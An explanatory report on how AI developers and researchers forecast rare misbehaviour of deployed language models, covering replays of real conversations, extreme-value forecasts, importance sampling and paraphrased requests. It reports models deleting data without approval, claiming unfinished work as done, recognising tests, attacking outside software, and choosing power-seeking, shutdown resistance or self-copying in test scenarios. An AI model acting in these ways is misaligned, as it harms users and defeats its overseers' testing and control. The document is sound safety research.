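Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and runs programs, because testers can't let an unreleased model delete real files to find out whether it would. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and network services that it can read but not change.

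Williams and colleagues tested the imitation on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. They showed another language model a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 per cent of the time with it, about the rate expected from guessing. OpenAI later reported figures of about 42 per cent for two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

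Before releasing Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 employee tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of replays, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original conversations, though these came from a mixture of models. As models improve, they may therefore be getting better at recognising replays as tests, which would weaken one of the method's advantages. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had shown such awareness.

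A model can have a low rate on employees' tasks and still behave badly in unusual situations. The system card also describes simulated hacking exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute. When Astra was not told whether the internet was off limits, it took malicious actions, such as attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. Ordinary programming work contains few such situations, so replaying it gives little warning of what a model would do in them.

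OpenAI has also struggled to check its forecasts against real results after each release. It changed its replay software so much after GPT-5.5 that it could not make a fair comparison for that model, as it acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 system card. To forecast changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in ChatGPT, the company compared replays using the new model and GPT-5.5. Errors that affect both replays equally cancel out, but the comparison gives only the relative change in how often each fault occurs.

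### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its contributors used older ChatGPT models for free and agreed to have their conversations released without identifying details. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

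For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These results are modest, but they came from conversations that were two to three years old, which suggests that many ordinary requests change slowly.

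WildChat was a much poorer guide to faults involving tools and longer tasks, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. Calculator hacking was a partial exception, because replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 produced it at a similar rate to real use, even though the fault did not exist when people wrote those conversations.

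Graders use a model's private reasoning to judge whether the model knew that a claim was false, but outside researchers usually can't read that reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. For concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a doubtful answer as certain, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled.

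Public conversations also let researchers compare different companies' models on the same requests. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic built around invented scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Since the prompts are public, other researchers could repeat the comparison with a judge from a different company.

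## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A developer who tests 10,000 queries has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answers, but should expect about 1,000 in a billion queries from users. Replaying 200,000 real conversations, as OpenAI did, would miss the problem about four times out of five. By the rule of three, 10,000 safe answers show only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion.

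Testing billions of queries costs too much, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from tests in which nothing went wrong.

### Elicitation probability

A model that refuses a query once may give dangerous instructions on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given unwanted behaviour. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

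Two chatbots with the same overall failure rate can have different elicitation probabilities. One may have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query, while the other may fail every time on one query in a million and never on the rest. The second is more dangerous once somebody finds the bad query, because that person can repeat it or pass it on.

Developers can estimate an elicitation probability by giving the model the same prompt many times and counting the failures. If they care about one particular sentence, they can instead multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each token in that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

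### Extending the line

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues use it to estimate the highest elicitation probability among many future queries from the highest probabilities in a small test.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

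ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.37. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line of scores never produces a probability outside that range.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of draws approximately follows a curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the upper tail then satisfies

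log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then a is −5.68 and b is −19.52. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q is −1.41, which converts to an elicitation probability of 1.7 per cent.

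| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A shortcut is to write each probability as 10 to the power −k. Every tenfold increase in queries then multiplies k by the same number, here two thirds, so k falls from 6 to 4 to 2.67 to 1.78. The forecast is sensitive to this multiplier, which depends on only ten scores. If chance had made the multiplier 0.75, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.6 per cent, and with a multiplier of 0.6 it would be 3.6 per cent.

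### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested two kinds of behaviour. For the first, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers then measured how likely four models were to answer with a particular sentence containing harmful information. For the second, they wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant, such as a sales or medical helper, and gave each assistant questions with two possible answers, one of which involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

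They made most of their forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
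|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen danger level | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in all the answers | 19 | 330 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The bell curve did badly because it fits ordinary queries well but extreme ones poorly. Its forecast for the most dangerous query was too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the line. Forecasts that are too low should worry developers more than those that are too high, because they could lead to the release of an unsafe model.

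An error factor of 47 is still large. The forecasts for the harmful sentence came within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, so the others must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 2,000. The probability of one exact sentence is also a poor measure of danger, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were wrong by a typical factor of only 1.5, compared with 3 when assuming that the highest value in the test would remain the highest.

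These forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues argue that this requires extending the line only slightly further, because the axis is logarithmic, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the trend used to forecast rare failures can change even a short way beyond the test data. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. From one set of these prompts, they forecast the highest probability, in a second and larger set, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one of the worse cases, it was about 60 times too low, although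 the second set was only eight times as large as the first.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high because random variation in the ten top scores tends to make the line too steep, which raises the forecast. A tail that bends upwards lowers the forecast relative to the true value, and errors of this second kind seem to have been larger on the toxic prompts.

### Measuring one query's risk with fewer samples

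Asking a model the same thing thousands of times is slow, so Jones and colleagues mostly limited themselves to one sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) needed fewer samples because they drew answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model and then corrected for the substitution.

To make the copy, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusing, and weaken it. They sample k answers from this copy, and another language model judges whether each one is harmful. The estimated risk of the query is

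(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x), summed over the k answers.

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write it, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe copy would. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy gives it once in five. Each time the copy gives that answer, it counts as 1/2,000. In 500 samples the copy gives it about 100 times, so the estimate is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. The original would probably not have given it at all in 500 attempts.

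If the unsafe copy differs too much from the original model, a few answers with very large weights can dominate the result. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few words, choosing the settings expected to give the smallest error. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling from the original model instead of an unsafe copy and focusing on the most informative half-written answers.

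Angell and colleagues tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They drew 10,000 direct samples per query, so they could check this only for risks down to about one in 10,000, and much smaller estimates depend on the weighting alone.

Direct sampling also showed that a single answer can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable words, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. Some of this increase may come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of requests even if the model never answered harmfully.

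### The same question in different words

Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests about biological hazards, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The paraphrases only reworded the requests and were not attempts to trick the model being tested, yet they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

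| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, since some will be high by luck, so the researchers drew new answers for 100 of the requests. With 100 attempts at each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11 per cent of the original requests and 61 per cent of the worst paraphrases, so luck does not explain most of the difference.

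A test with one wording per question can therefore miss nearly all the risk. If people used the 25 paraphrases equally often, and 24 of them were as safe for Phi-4 as the original, the average risk would still be 0.76 per cent, about 8,000 times the figure for the original wording. The person asking could not tell which wording was dangerous. The most dangerous wording also varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B's worst paraphrase was not the one that worked best on the other two.

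### When future queries differ from past ones

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They hope that past queries often represent future ones, but did not test what happens when past queries are unrepresentative.

Angell and colleagues did not test this either. They randomly assigned 30 per cent of their paraphrases to a test set and used them to forecast the highest risk among the other 70 per cent. If a share F of test queries has a risk no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. The forecasts were close, but with 25 paraphrases of each request, a random split puts versions of almost every request in both sets. The result therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, which is an easier task than forecasting the risk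 of new requests. The formula also treats queries as independent, although people copy wordings from each other.

Suppose people send Phi-4 a billion queries, and a million of them are the question about xenophobia. At first, only 100 people happen to use the risky wording. Then somebody posts it online, and 100,000 people use it.

| | Before the post | After the post |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with the risky wording | 100 | 100,000 |
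| Harmful answers expected | 20 | 19,000 |
| Highest elicitation probability | 19% | 19% |

The number of harmful answers has risen almost a thousandfold, though the model is the same and its most dangerous query is no more likely to elicit one. Even a perfect forecast of the highest elicitation probability would not have predicted this rise. A forecast of how often harmful answers occur would have been accurate until the post, but far too low afterwards.

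The forecast can also miss failures that arise from a new use. Suppose a few people have begun asking a general chatbot to adjust their medicines, and their questions make up one query in 10,000. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores then all come from other subjects, so the line through them can't be used to forecast failures on questions about medicines.

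Schwarzer and Niekum studied such forecasts using a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. Forecasts from such tests were typically too low. When the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the later set contained only the other kinds, the average squared error of the forecasts rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. Schwarzer and Niekum also proved that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of similarity and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, given enough queries.

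### Updating forecasts and running trials

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers continue forecasting after release by measuring the highest elicitation probability among recent queries and refitting the line as the mix of queries changes. This is the best of their proposals for dealing with changes in how people use a model, but it detects a change only after it has begun. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 random queries a day. The risky wording would turn up in these checks about once in 1,000 days before the post and about once a day afterwards. Even with Angell and colleagues' method, at 500 samples per query, the checks would require five million extra answers every day.

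Small trial releases replace queries that a developer invented with queries from real people, and forecasting can then extend the results to more users. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a trial can't account for changes over time. People in a two-week trial have little chance to discover new uses or learn tricks from each other.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They trained it so that its highest risk scores would lie close to the line fitted to a small test. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. The training worked about as well when the later prompts differed from the test prompts. However, it needed samples of the later prompts, which a developer doesn't have for a use nobody has thought of yet.

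### Searching for failures without knowing their rate

Developers can also search for inputs that cause failures, for example by having a program revise a prompt repeatedly until the model misbehaves. This can uncover a dangerous wording before anyone posts it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of exploration, which shows what rare failures look like, from estimating how likely they are.

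A search program chooses prompts that are likely to cause failures, so 500 failures in 1,000 attempts does not mean that half of all users will see one. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find a prompt so strange that nobody would type it, or miss a common problem by looking in the wrong place. Forecasts can still help direct a search. When the researchers used forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks, they picked the better option 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice.

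Researchers can search for rare failures and still calculate how often they occur. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, begin with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 10 per cent that cause the worst behaviour, which sets a cut-off. They make variations of these prompts, accept only those that cause behaviour at least as bad as the cut-off, and repeat the process with a stricter cut-off. Each round therefore represents the worst tenth of the previous one. In one experiment, which used 3,700 prompts, they looked for prompts that made the model Qwen3-14B repeat itself endlessly. After three rounds of selection, 41 per cent of the prompts did so, which gives a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about 4 in 10,000.

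That rate applies only to the random prompts Eshra and colleagues started with, each made of 40 word fragments generated by a formula. When they changed the formula, some estimates for the same model changed by up to a factor of about 100. They warn that their figures do not estimate how often a fault would occur in real use.

Both this method and Angell and colleagues' unsafe copy give a rate because the researchers know how much their search favoured bad cases and can correct for it. They can calculate how likely a model is to write a particular answer, but nobody can do the same for a question a person might type. A developer who finds a dangerous wording can train the model to handle it without knowing how common that wording is. To learn how many people are using it, the developer has to count its uses in recent conversations, and count again after it spreads.
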